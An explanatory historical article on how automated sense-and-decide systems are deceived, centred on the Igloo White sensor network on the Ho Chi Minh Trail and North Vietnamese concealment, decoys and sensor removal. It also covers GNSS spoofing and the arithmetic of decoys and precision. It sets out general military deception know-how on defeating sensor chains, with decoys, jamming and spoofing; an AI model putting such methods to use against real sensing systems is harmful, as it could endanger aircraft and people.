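# Deceiving automated sensing and targeting systems, from the Ho Chi Minh Trail to AI

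## How a sense-and-decide system works and how it can be deceived

A sense-and-decide system is a chain of sensing, interpretation, decision, action and assessment in which machines do part of the interpreting or deciding. Armed forces have built such systems since the 1960s, mostly to find enemies who are hard to see and to strike them quickly. An early example was the American sensor network along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Recent systems use trained models, which are software that learns from examples to recognize objects in images or other data. Opponents have responded with hiding places, dummies and false signals. The people running the systems have often believed success figures that were far too high.

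Such a failure can occur because the opponent hid the real targets, because the opponent fed the system false inputs, or because the system's owners counted its results badly. These causes look much alike from headquarters, since each leaves the staff with a false picture of what happened. But they need different remedies. For example, a better sensor may find a hidden truck without correcting a bad count.

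### The links of the chain

The American armed forces divide the process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, describes what each step receives and passes on. A slightly different division is more useful for studying deception, one that separates the sensor from the message and the message from the person who reads it.

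A sense-and-decide system starts with a sensor. The sensor measures a target's physical signature, such as heat, sound, ground vibration or a radar echo, rather than the target itself, so any object with the same signature produces the same reading. The U.S. Army's deception manual, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), lists suppressing signatures to make a force look smaller, amplifying them to make it look larger, and overloading the enemy's sensors with false indicators.

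The reading then travels by cable, radio or satellite to the person or machine that interprets it. An opponent can block this relay or add false traffic to it, even when the sensor is working perfectly. American doctrine calls adding false traffic electromagnetic intrusion, which *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2020) defines as the insertion of energy into transmission paths to deceive operators or cause confusion.

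Interpretation turns sensor readings into reports, such as a report that a truck was at a certain place at a certain time. The interpreter may be an analyst, a program that compares readings with stored patterns, or a trained model. In every case, the system flags an object when its resemblance to a target passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. An opponent who knows roughly which pattern triggers a report can produce that pattern where there is no target, or disrupt it on a real vehicle. Trained models can also be deceived by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model misread them.

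The next step is to decide what to do with a detection. Under the joint targeting doctrine, a new detection may become a target, be observed further or be dropped, and the staff checks it against the law of war and the rules of engagement before anyone fires. The U.S. Army manual treats the decision maker as the real object of deception. Sensors, intelligence services and news media are "conduits" to that person, and a deception fails if it changes what a commander believes but not what the commander does. Conduits also contain filters, where someone condenses the information or adds a bias, so a false signal may arrive late or altered. Deceivers can also exploit habit. The manual's example is Egypt, which mobilized reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, by which time no one believed a correct warning of the date. People using automated systems are also prone to automation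 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence.

The action is usually a strike on a set of coordinates. Delay helps the opponent at this stage, because if a vehicle drives off after it is detected, the weapon hits empty ground. If the trackers lose the vehicle, the staff has to fix its position again and may have to search for it again first. An opponent can also interfere with the satellite navigation that many weapons use to steer.

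After the strike, analysts carry out damage assessment, the process of judging what an attack destroyed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into three reports:

- The first is due one to two hours after information comes in. It gives a hit or a miss and usually rests on a single source.
- The second, due within four to six hours, combines all sources and estimates whether the target can still do its job.
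- The third appears daily and covers a whole target system, such as a fuel network.

The doctrine tells analysts to consider whether the enemy has used camouflage and deception to make damage look smaller or larger than it is. For example, scorch marks painted on an intact bridge may prevent a second attack, and wreckage scattered around a dummy may lead the attacker to record a real target as destroyed.

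The results then go up to commanders as totals. Each total is an unverified claim of success until someone compares it with ground truth, which is what was really there, as established by a source independent of the system. In wartime the enemy usually holds the area, so the comparison comes late or never.

A long chain also makes deception harder, because a false signal has to get through every stage. The joint deception doctrine quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2006) says a deception can fail because the enemy doesn't receive the story, doesn't believe it, can't act on it or discovers the trick. The U.S. Army manual adds a principle named after R. V. Jones, a British professor who worked on scientific intelligence. It states that deception becomes more difficult as the enemy gains more channels for checking the real situation, but that the story becomes more convincing as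 the deceiver controls more of those channels. Two sensors of different types may therefore protect a system better than twenty of the same type.

Efforts to strike faster can remove that protection. Joint doctrine allows for a single aircraft with sensors and weapons to carry out every step from finding a target to assessing the strike, with a much shorter approval process. If a dummy launcher looks real on the aircraft's camera, the same camera is then used to judge whether the strike destroyed it.

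### Concealment, decoys, spoofing and jamming

Military writers group these methods in different ways. Finabel (2025), a European center for cooperation between armies, follows American doctrine in treating concealment, camouflage and decoys as one set of tools. This section focuses on how each method affects the chain.

Concealment keeps sensors from detecting a real target. Nothing reaches the later links in the chain, so the commander cannot tell a well-hidden convoy from an empty road.

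A decoy is a false object that the enemy is meant to detect and mistake for a real target. It can succeed even when every piece of equipment in the chain is working as designed. The American definition that Finabel quotes covers imitations meant to deceive surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation, so a decoy can work on either the sensor or the interpreter. It has to resemble the target only in the respect that the sensor measures. A radar decoy, for example, needs the right echo but doesn't have to look like the target. DSIAC's *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (2023), a report from a Pentagon information center, describes recent decoys that mimic electromagnetic signatures and counter radar-guided threats, including anti-ship missiles. Unlike concealment, which leaves the chain with nothing to act on, decoys give it more to process and use up its weapons.

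In spoofing, the opponent feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine, with no need for a physical object. Many current cases involve satellite navigation systems such as GPS. *ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI* (Niknejad, 2026), prepared for the United Nations' civil aviation agency, explains that ground transmitters broadcast imitation satellite signals strong enough to overpower the real ones. The receiver then calculates a false position, time or altitude and passes it to other aircraft systems. After the attack, a receiver may appear to have recovered while false data remain in its memory, and the position errors can return hours later. Only a full power cycle or cold restart guarantees recovery.

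Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that nobody can use it, and people generally notice. In its bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that flight crews typically notice jamming at once but may be slow to detect spoofing. EASA therefore considers spoofing the greater safety risk. The symptoms overlap, though, and crews have no specific cockpit alert to distinguish them.

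Jamming is not always obvious. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while German transmitters jammed British radar. According to the U.S. Army manual, the Germans had jammed the radar sites at the same time every day beforehand, until the British operators believed atmospheric conditions were causing the interference.

The categories overlap. Chaff, which consists of thin metal strips that reflect radar, can act as either jamming or a decoy. A cloud of chaff that hides an aircraft acts as jamming, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define to include reflected energy. A small bundle acts as a decoy if its echo resembles that of a single aircraft.

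### What decoys do to precision

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. Suppose an area contains T real targets, D decoys and N empty places. At an empty place the system can raise a false alarm, a detection report when no target is present. If it flags real targets at rate h, decoys at rate d and empty places at rate f, then:

precision = hT / (hT + dD + fN)

Suppose an area contains 100 real targets, 1,000 empty places and no decoys, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.02. The system flags 90 real targets and 20 empty places, so its precision is 82%. If the opponent then sets out 200 decoys and the system flags 60% of them, the number of flagged objects rises from 110 to 230 and precision drops to 39%. The detection rate for real targets is still 90%, so a trial on a test range with real vehicles would produce the same good result as before.

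The consequences depend on the supply of weapons. Suppose that each strike destroys whatever it hits and that headquarters counts each strike as a kill. If the force can strike everything the system flags, reported kills rise from 110 to 230, but the enemy still loses the same 90 targets. If only 110 strikes are available and the force spreads them at random over the flagged objects, the number of real targets struck falls from 90 to about 43, while reported kills stay at 110. A commander who watches only the reported total will see progress in the first case and no change in the second.

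Three further variations, with equally invented numbers, show how the parts of the formula interact.

| Situation | Real targets flagged | Decoys flagged | Empty places flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 90 | 0 | 20 | 110 | 82% |
| 200 decoys | 90 | 120 | 20 | 230 | 39% |
| 200 decoys, stricter threshold (h = 0.6, d = 0.2, f = 0.01) | 60 | 40 | 10 | 110 | 55% |
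| No decoys, better concealment (h = 0.45) | 45 | 0 | 20 | 65 | 69% |
| No decoys, 10,000 empty places | 90 | 0 | 200 | 290 | 31% |

A stricter threshold is a natural response to decoys, but whether it helps depends on how many weapons the force has. With 110 strikes, the force now hits 60 real targets, up from 43. With enough weapons to strike every flagged object, the stricter threshold reduces the number of real targets hit from 90 to 60. Concealment lowers the total number of flagged objects, which a hopeful staff could read as a sign that the enemy is running out of vehicles.

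Decoys enter the formula only as the product dD, so 400 crude dummies that deceive the system 30% of the time do as much harm as 200 good ones that deceive it 60% of the time. The rates will also change during a campaign as analysts learn to recognize dummies and the opponent improves them. Operators need ground truth to calculate precision, because their own detection records give only the total flagged, not how many were real targets.

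### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

Headquarters count strikes and wrecks as proxy measures, which are countable quantities that stand in for a goal that is harder to count. For example, they may count trucks hit in place of supplies stopped. A proxy can diverge from the goal even when every report is accurate, since an enemy with plenty of spare trucks can lose fifty and still deliver the supplies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a mission may hit the right target at the right time and still not achieve the objective if planners have not clearly linked the target to the objective.

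The divergence tends to grow once people start using the number to manage, as the economist Charles Goodhart observed in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the measure with the most stable past relationship to incomes and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

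In Goodhart's explanation, people under control change their behavior to meet a target, and the authorities may let manipulation pass so that they can claim the target worked. Both are easy to imagine in an air force where crews earn credit for kills and their commanders earn credit for the total. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that the law covers several distinct failures, in which further pressure on a metric brings no benefit or does harm. A defender who uses decoys also has reasons to push the kill count up, since every false kill uses up one of the attacker's weapons and reassures the attacker's headquarters.

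Goodhart meant the remark as a humorous throwaway line and based it on limited observation, so it describes only a tendency. A kill count can remain useful if someone outside the system regularly checks it against evidence on the ground.

### Errors without an opponent

A system that searches a very large area for a few targets can produce mostly false alarms even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. In the last row of the table, the system searches 10,000 empty places instead of 1,000, with the same 2% false-alarm rate. Precision falls to 31%, lower than with 200 decoys.

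Signals can also go wrong without anyone intending it. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organizations, lists solar and atmospheric effects, malfunctioning equipment and reflections from nearby objects among the causes of poor satellite navigation. Niknejad classes some spoofing as unintentional, such as when repeaters rebroadcast genuine signals with a slight delay.

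Civil aircraft can also pick up false GPS signals meant for someone else. EASA reports that terrain-warning systems have given false "pull up" alarms, some of which led crews to climb steeply without coordination. In its 2024 final report, the GPS Spoofing WorkGroup, organized by the industry body OPSGROUP, called the number of false alerts "astounding" and described a growing normalization of risk. Its members feared losing decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain.

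Damage figures also contain unintentional errors. Two crews may report the same burning truck, and a third may bomb the wreck the next morning. When no data arrive about a strike, analysts usually leave the assessment blank, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also let them enter a predicted result as a placeholder. They can then refine the prediction with later information, such as confirmation that a guided bomb fell through cloud onto its programmed coordinates. This confirmation doesn't show whether a truck was there, and the cloud may have kept anyone from seeing.

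## The sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1966–1972

By the spring of 1966 Robert McNamara, the U.S. secretary of defense, had lost faith in Rolling Thunder, the year-old bombing campaign against North Vietnam. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, McNamara estimated that each additional thousand flights a month would cost $20 million and result in the loss of four aircraft and their crews, while barely affecting the enemy. That summer American aircraft destroyed most of the oil storage at the port of Haiphong, but the war in the South went on as before because the North Vietnamese kept their fuel in small hidden dumps.

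Supplies for that war traveled down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, rivers and footpaths through the mountains of eastern Laos. Jungle hid much of it from the air, and trucks drove mainly at night. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large ground forces to block the route.

In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a barrier of mines and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would need six or seven divisions and take up to four years, according to John Correll's history *Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). McNamara then put the idea to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They reported in August that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support operations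 in the South. They proposed replacing it with two barriers, one against soldiers just below the border between the two Vietnams and one against vehicles in Laos. Aircraft would scatter aspirin-sized mines that made a noise when stepped on or driven over, and microphones adapted from submarine hunting would pick up the sound. They also warned that the enemy could respond by tricking the sensors or finding new routes.

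In September, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to comment, McNamara gave Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird a year to build the system. The strongpoints and barbed wire in Vietnam accomplished little because North Vietnamese artillery shelled the construction crews. The tiny mines also failed because humidity ruined the explosive. One American colonel drove a staff car over a patch of them without setting any off. That left a network of sensors, aircraft and computers in Laos and Thailand, best known by its later code name, Igloo White. Starting on December 1, 1967, an Air Force unit called Task Force Alpha ran it from Nakhon Phanom, a base in Thailand near the Laotian border.

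### One truck's passage through the system

The system detected trucks with sensors that aircraft dropped along the road in strings, typically of three to eight. Planners at Nakhon Phanom chose where each string would go, and the American ambassador in Laos had to approve it, which usually took three or four days. Slow Navy patrol planes dropped the sensors at first. After ground fire brought down several of the planes, F-4 fighters took over, flying straight and level at 550 knots. A camera photographed the ground at each release, and staff used the pictures to locate each sensor to within 40 to 60 meters, according to *Igloo White, July 1968* (Caine, 1970), one of the Air Force's classified wartime histories.

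The most common type, the ADSID, lodged nose-first in the soil and detected vibrations. Another, the Acoubuoy, hung from the trees by its parachute and carried a microphone. When a truck drove past, a sensor transmitted its identifying code by radio. The signal was too weak to reach the computer at Nakhon Phanom, Thailand, so a four-engined EC-121 circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet relayed it. The computer sorted the codes by sensor and by minute and printed a new sheet every five minutes. This process was normally automatic for vibration sensors, but specialists first listened to the sound from microphones and typed in a letter for what they heard, such as T for truck, A for aircraft or V for voices.

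The sheet then landed on the table of a target assessment officer, usually a lieutenant on an eight-hour shift. Gatlin (1968), in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, an earlier history in the same series, describes the work as it was in March 1968. Each sheet covered 50 minutes, with a column of numbers for every sensor. Many of the numbers came from explosions, gunfire, animals, thunder or a sensor that was simply too lively. A blank column might mean an empty road, a dead battery or a bad landing. The officer looked for sensors that had fired one after another along the road, at intervals that a vehicle could produce. Two calculations followed:

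speed = distance between two sensors / time between their first activations

arrival time = time at the last sensor + remaining distance / speed

The officer estimated the number of trucks from how long each sensor stayed active, since a longer convoy takes longer to pass. In Gatlin's example, the estimate was five trucks heading north at 17 kilometers per hour. The truck count depended on the gaps between trucks, which the sensors did not measure directly.

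The speed estimate was also imprecise because the sheet recorded times in whole minutes. If the sheet showed two sensors 850 meters apart firing three minutes apart, the trucks' calculated speed was 17 kilometers per hour. But the true interval could have been two and a half minutes, which would make their speed about 20. Over the next five kilometers, that difference would change the arrival time by about three minutes. More sensors reduced the error, and later strings built for directing strikes had eight to twelve.

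In early 1968 the officer's part ended with a report to an airborne command post, a transport aircraft full of radios. Controllers there decided whether to send a forward air controller, the pilot of a light spotter plane, to look for the trucks, and whether to attack them. Task Force Alpha had no further role until October 1968, when it began directing strike aircraft over part of the trail from its own control room. The Air Force returned that job to the airborne command post in April 1969, after finding that the people directing the aircraft did not need to sit beside the people reading the sensors.

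In November 1969, a program called Commando Bolt shortened the time between detection and strike. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at computer screens in Nakhon Phanom and watched sensor activations arrive minute by minute. They could compare one sensor with another or ask a specialist to listen in. If they judged the target to be real, they switched to a map where the computer moved a "worm" along the road at the convoy's calculated speed. The computer also kept updating the convoy's arrival time at preset strike points. The pilot and the officer then decided whether to order a strike, for example on a point called Echo at 36 minutes past the hour.

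Aircrews often never saw the trucks. They generally dropped cluster weapons that covered a strip about 900 meters long, extending 335 meters to either side of the target. A convoy moving at 17 kilometers per hour would take a little over three minutes to drive the length of that strip, so the large area covered made up for some of the error in timing. Brigadier General William Evans, who oversaw the Air Force's use of sensors, told reporters in 1971 that the sensors identified a zone and aircraft used area weapons to cover it.

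### How many sensors, and at what cost

Aircraft dropped over 20,000 sensors in Laos, and 80% of them worked after landing, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. That figure of 20,000 is the total for the whole program, though some accounts give it as the size of the network. Early sensors shared 31 radio channels with 27 tone codes each, so at most 837 could be told apart at one time. Gatlin records 359 working on March 23, 1968, about half of them around Khe Sanh and the border between the two Vietnams. In the main truck-hunting area, 177 of the 886 sensors dropped since December still worked.

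Most sensor losses came from short lives and rough landings. Acoubuoys lasted six or seven days on average, though planners had expected ten. One ran for 55 days and kept in use a code that the staff needed for a replacement. Sensors introduced in October 1968 accepted radio commands, so operators could silence them to save batteries or turn on a microphone to listen. By February 1971 a third generation had replaced all older types and raised the limit to slightly more than 2,000.

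The cost is harder to establish. In 1966 the Jason scientists expected to spend about $800 million, not counting aircraft, and McNamara told President Johnson that the whole barrier, including the part in Vietnam, would cost roughly $1 billion. The sensors can have accounted for only a small part of these sums. Nalty reports that in 1972 an ADSID cost $619 and the most expensive common type $2,997. At those prices, 20,000 sensors would have cost between $12 million and $60 million.

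The larger expenses were development, computers and flying. In January and February 1968, aircraft flew 1,242 missions to plant, protect and monitor the sensors and to sow the accompanying mines. That total excludes flights to find or bomb targets. The EC-121 relay aircraft carried crews of up to 22, and about 400 people worked for Task Force Alpha. The Air Force tried to replace the EC-121s with small Beech airplanes, which it expected to do the job for a fifth of the cost, but the Beech airplanes' engines kept failing.

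### Khe Sanh

The network had been running for less than two months when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, in the northwest corner of South Vietnam. Task Force Alpha had just begun to test whether sensors could find soldiers walking down the trail. It broke off the test and used the sensors to defend the base.

Here the system worked well. The center at Nakhon Phanom followed groups of soldiers from sensor to sensor and passed their positions to the Marines, who could shell them if they were within artillery range of the base. Nalty describes a night attack on one of the hilltop outposts that the Marines stopped with shellfire based on sensor data. Part of the attacking force had apparently turned off across ground without sensors and reached a different hill, where the defenders drove it back only after fierce fighting. Although this was only one night, it is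 unusually good evidence because the same attack included a force that the sensors tracked and one that they missed. Colonel David Lownds, the Marine commander, called the sensors a valuable tool, though not a panacea.

The American headquarters in Vietnam went further and credited the sensors with a key role in directing the strikes that broke the siege. The sensors' contribution is difficult to separate from that of the weapons. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, gave most of the credit to B-52 bombers.

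Soldiers were also easier to find at Khe Sanh than on the trail, because they had to gather around a small base with few approaches, and the defenders knew roughly where to expect them. Even so, American shells and bombs set off so many sensors that the assessment officers couldn't log all the activations until the staff found ways to screen some out. Seymour Deitchman, a Pentagon official who had taken part in the Jason study, visited Nakhon Phanom during the siege and reported that the system could estimate the size of a group of soldiers to the nearest hundred, but could not show what a strike had done to them. The system never became good at finding soldiers on the trail, partly because the planners did not know which footpaths the soldiers used.

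### How well it detected trucks

At first, radio interference, faults on the relay aircraft and overloaded equipment at Nakhon Phanom kept 40–60% of the data from reaching the assessment officers. By early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17%, according to Caine.

In the first season against trucks, from December 1967 to March 1968, the center nominated 4,665 possible targets, and aircrews verified 547 of them, or 12%. They never looked for roughly half of the targets, because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft and the fighting in South Vietnam, so the 12% doesn't measure the system's precision. They verified a little under a quarter of the targets they did look for. When they found nothing, the cause could have been a false alarm, but it could also have been cloud, trees or a truck that had driven on.

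A November 1969 study by Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that ran the air war over southern Laos, produced a much better result. It compared the assessment officers' truck counts with the numbers forward air controllers had confirmed by eye. The two were very close, although the officers tended to count slightly too many trucks in large convoys. This is good evidence that the officers could count a convoy once they had found it. But a comparison with confirmed sightings can't measure how often a promising sequence was not caused by a truck, or how many trucks passed without a report.

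In January 1970 the Air Force tested the sensors without the computer center. Three spotter planes carried portable receivers and read two strings directly, in an area where the relay aircraft could not receive the signals. *Igloo White, January 1970–September 1971* (Shields, 1971) reports that over ten days the navigators recorded 402 activations and identified 31 sequences that looked like truck movements. Crews investigated 15 of the sequences and sighted 31 trucks. The matching totals are a coincidence, since some sequences must have come from more than one truck. The sensors clearly led the crews to real traffic, but the results don't include how many of the 15 sequences turned up nothing, and no one checked the other 16.

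Task Force Alpha later argued against installing the receivers on many planes, because a navigator would have little time to log activations while searching for trucks through a night-vision device and keeping the plane above the road.

Gaps in coverage limited the network more than counting errors did. In April 1971 Seventh Air Force reported that sensor strings covered only 3.5% of the roads in Laos that vehicles could use. The strings probably detected more than 3.5% of the traffic, because planners put them at border crossings and other important points. Between strings, a truck could park, unload or turn off without triggering a sensor. The North Vietnamese were also building one or two miles of new road a day at the height of the bombing, and in 1972 their tanks reached South Vietnam after traveling the whole trail undetected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

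The assessment officers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. All those Gatlin interviewed in 1968 wanted more reports from pilots who had gone to look. Without these reports, an officer who mistook thunder for a convoy might never find out. Later disputes over how many trucks the strikes destroyed also arose because observers often could not see the result.

### Checking one sensor with another

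Engine detectors offered a way to check a signal without sending an aircraft. They picked up radio noise from the ignition of gasoline engines, not sound or ground vibration. Between March and June 1971, Task Force Alpha placed 44 of them alongside sensors it already trusted. On roads, about 80% of the detectors' activations matched sequences from the other sensors. The detectors missed diesel vehicles, which have no spark ignition, and lightning sometimes set them off.

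Engine detectors were more useful at truck parks, where vehicles might sit under the trees for hours. Task Force Alpha normally turned on its microphones there at random, and technicians heard trucks only 6% of the time. When they listened only after an engine detector had fired, they confirmed trucks 50% of the time, so the same amount of listening identified about eight times as many trucks. Shields adds that using the two sensors together would also let the staff monitor an area four to five times as large.

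The two percentages describe how well the technicians used their time, not how accurate the devices were. Random listening mostly failed because no truck was running at that moment, and technicians could use the detector to decide when to listen. An unconfirmed activation was not necessarily a false alarm, since the two devices came down separately and could land too far apart to pick up the same vehicle.

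The check worked because lightning can set off an engine detector but does not sound like a truck on a microphone. The method still missed diesel engines, because the detector did not respond to them, and the North Vietnamese were using more diesel tanks and bulldozers. In June 1971 Task Force Alpha proposed putting a detector and a microphone in one case so that they would land together. The Air Force did not expect delivery before October 1972, and the campaign against the trail had ended by then.

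### The jamming risk

All of these sensors relied on a weak radio signal to an aircraft. Studies in 1966 had identified this link as the part of the system an enemy would most likely jam. Protecting it would have delayed development and procurement, so the planners accepted the risk.

North Vietnam is not known to have exploited the weakness, but the Americans accidentally jammed their own sensor signals. On several occasions in 1968, the number of signals coming through the relay aircraft dropped sharply, which looked to the staff at Nakhon Phanom much like a lack of traffic. Caine reports that they eventually traced the drop to EB-66s, American electronic-warfare planes that were jamming enemy radar in support of B-52 raids.

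The problem returned in October 1970, when interference disrupted data from two relay orbits for 90 minutes. Air Force specialists examined 29 incidents from early 1971 and found that they correlated strongly with jamming by B-52s and their escorts. A North Vietnamese missile radar operated on frequencies close to those of the sensors, so jamming the radar could also disrupt the relay. Little data was lost. In May 1971 the American command approved replacing the seven most vulnerable channels.

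That September, Task Force Alpha said that the enemy had never tried to interfere with the system electronically. It expected the number of sensors, their wide spacing and the jungle to limit any attempt. It also asked for every precaution to keep the weakness secret.

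## How North Vietnam hid from and misled the sensors

North Vietnam built roads that the Americans did not know about, hid traffic under leaves and sent supplies by river and pipeline. Its soldiers also destroyed sensors, and its laborers set out dummy trucks. The evidence is much weaker for the best-known stories, which involve tape recordings, herds of animals and buckets of urine. The table shows which link of the chain each countermeasure attacked.

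| Countermeasure | Link attacked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Canopies, night driving, scattered dumps | Sensing from the air, and so the choice of where to plant ground sensors | Strong: American wartime reports and official history |
| Bypasses, rivers, pipelines, Cambodian ports | Sensing | Strong: official history and staff analyses |
| Removing or destroying sensors | Sensing | Strong for foot soldiers: prisoners, defectors and recordings |
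| Recognizing sensor drops from the aircraft's dive | Sensing | Fair: one North Vietnamese general |
| Dummy truck parks | Interpretation | Fair: American wartime reports, without numbers |
| Recorded truck noise | Interpretation | Weak: a possibility raised in an official history |
| Animals driven up the trail, urine hung in trees | Sensing | Weak: a magazine article that gives no source |
| Trucks circling to imitate a convoy | Interpretation | Unverified: hearsay that a former analyst disputes |
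| Convoys between the day and night patrols | Action | Strong: official history, mainly for 1971–72 |
| Fuel cans set to burn in wrecked trucks | Damage assessment | Fair: American wartime reports, without numbers |

### Hidden roads

A canopy of leaves hid the road from pilots and cameras. It did not stop ground vibration, so a truck driving under it could still set off a sensor beside the road. But the canopy made it less likely that a sensor would be there, because planners could plant sensors only along routes they had already found, and they found most routes from the air.

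Laborers added to the jungle's cover by building trellises over the roads and hanging vines and fresh branches from them. Nalty bases this description on Air Force reports from 1969 to 1972. Citing *Bitter Victory* (1986), by the journalist Robert Shaplen, he adds that by January 1973 trucks could drive the length of the trail under cover except at rivers, where some crossed on bridges built below the water's surface. By then, the American campaign against the trail had been over for months. Drivers probably had less cover in 1970, when heavy bombing had left some stretches open to the sky.

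Darkness also protected the trucks, which had largely stopped moving by day in 1966, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005). Drivers covered the same stretch every night, so they could manage with little or no light. At about three in the morning, they began looking for a place to unload and hide.

The North Vietnamese also scattered their supplies. Task Force Alpha, the unit that ran the network, planted microphones around suspected storage areas. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of Shields's 1971 Air Force history, reports that even well-placed microphones usually picked up little activity. It also quotes a wartime objection that by the time pilots and photographs had shown where microphones might be useful, the staff would already know whether the place was worth bombing.

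Tree cover did not always conceal truck traffic. A former target analyst at Nakhon Phanom told the travel website The Ho Chi Minh Trail that at the start of each dry season, trucks raised clouds of red dust that settled on the treetops, where photo interpreters could easily see it against the green.

The Air Force also tried binoculars with special filters, which made cloth and some camouflage paint appear to pulsate while real leaves looked steady. Observers used the binoculars to find guns hidden under nets of fresh foliage. Nalty reports that the device worked almost exactly as planned, but the Air Force bought only five, and the company that took over the manufacturer abandoned the project.

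### Routes without sensors

The trail was also too large for the network to cover. It may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and American analysts estimated that 19,450 engineers and laborers were working on it by the 1968–69 dry season. A new bypass took drivers around a bombed stretch and any sensors planted beside it, whether or not the builders knew about the sensors.

In the rainy season, boats carried much of the cargo, and Task Force Alpha had few ways to track them. In September 1971, almost four years after the network began operating, the task force was still planning a test string of engine detectors along the Se Kong River, using devices left over from an earlier trial. About a thousand miles of pipeline also carried fuel without convoys that the sensors could detect.

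Starting in 1966, North Vietnam also landed supplies at Cambodian ports and moved them overland to South Vietnam, on a route that avoided the sensors in Laos. The route was older than the sensor network, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says it became more important in 1968, when air strikes on the trail intensified. North Vietnam lost it in 1970, after Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, fell from power.

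### Finding and disabling sensors

North Vietnamese soldiers knew about the sensors and destroyed some of them. Shields summarizes what prisoners and defectors told interrogators. In briefings at stations along the route, troops walking south learned what sensors looked like and where to expect them. They searched the ground and trees before making camp. Where they suspected sensors, they walked slowly, whispered and cut firewood instead of breaking it. Soldiers who found a sensor burned it, stabbed it with a bayonet or turned it over and jammed its antennas into the ground.

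These precautions suggest that the soldiers only partly understood the sensors. Whispering helps against a microphone, but the most common sensor detected vibration. They also didn't know that tilting a sensor far enough would switch it off. All the men interrogated had traveled on foot, so their statements do not show what the truck drivers knew.

Some sensors recorded people removing them. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two recordings. In one, which the Air Force played for a Senate committee, a work crew chopped down a tree to reach a sensor and the tree fell on them. In the other, a sergeant told a soldier to climb up and fetch a sensor's parachute so that the sergeant's girlfriend could make a dress from it.

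Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, a North Vietnamese officer cited by Nalty, described a more methodical approach. He said troops believed they could tell a sensor drop from an attack because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object seemed to fall more slowly. This fits American practice, since F-4s flew straight and level when they planted sensors. Once soldiers knew roughly where the devices had landed, they could search for them.

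Losing a sensor did not always matter. The former analyst says that he and his colleagues would easily have noticed if one went missing from a string of four to six, and that removing a sensor made no difference if its battery had already run out.

### Stories of false signals

Nalty writes that the North Vietnamese could also deceive a sensor, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". For this passage he cites Shaplen's book and two others by journalists, Denis Warner's *Certain Victory* and Tad Szulc's *The Illusion of Peace*, both from 1978, but he doesn't specify what each book supports. The story may therefore go back to 1978, but Nalty gives no date, place or unit for any actual instance.

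A recording would have been of limited use along a road. It might deceive a microphone, but the staff relied mainly on vibration sensors there. A convincing false convoy also had to set off several sensors in order, at the intervals a vehicle would produce. A recording would have been more useful at a truck park, because in July 1971 Task Force Alpha introduced a method that let it call for strikes based on sounds alone. It had called for only two such strikes by the end of that month, with unknown results.

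According to a 2004 history of Igloo White in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese tried to confuse the sensors by herding animals along the trail and putting buckets of urine among the branches. The stories may be older than the article, but it cites no witness or document for either of them.

Animals did set off vibration sensors, but a herd would have to move as fast as a truck to pass for trucks. A truck traveling at 17 kilometers per hour covers the 850 meters between two sensors in three minutes, while cattle walking at 4 kilometers per hour need about 13. An assessment officer who calculated the speed should have noticed the difference.

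Buckets of urine could deceive only a chemical sensor. The article mentions one, a "people sniffer", but the main types that Shields lists for the trail did not detect chemicals, so urine would not have affected them.

There are also stories of trucks driving in circles around a sensor to imitate a long convoy. *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* repeats the claim but calls it unverified. The former analyst considers it unlikely, because pilots would have seen the trucks by day, and the narrow, cratered roads would have made circling extremely difficult at night. He overstates his case when he says that Nalty's book contains no reference to such tactics, since Nalty does discuss deceiving the sensors. When only one sensor in a string became very active, the analysts assumed it was faulty. They therefore would not have mistaken a truck circling a single sensor for a convoy, but they would not have recognized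 the trick either.

Successful deception is hard to find in the records, because a false convoy that everyone believed would be recorded as a real one. The 1971 trial of engine detectors allows a rough check. The detectors agreed with the other sensors in 80% of cases. Shields attributes the other 20% to diesel vehicles, which produce no ignition noise (12%), and to weather and lightning (8%).

Animals and loudspeakers don't produce ignition noise either, so any false convoys they created on those roads would probably be among the 12%. There could have been some deception, but not a great deal. The trial lasted about ten weeks and used strings the staff already trusted, so conditions elsewhere may have been different.

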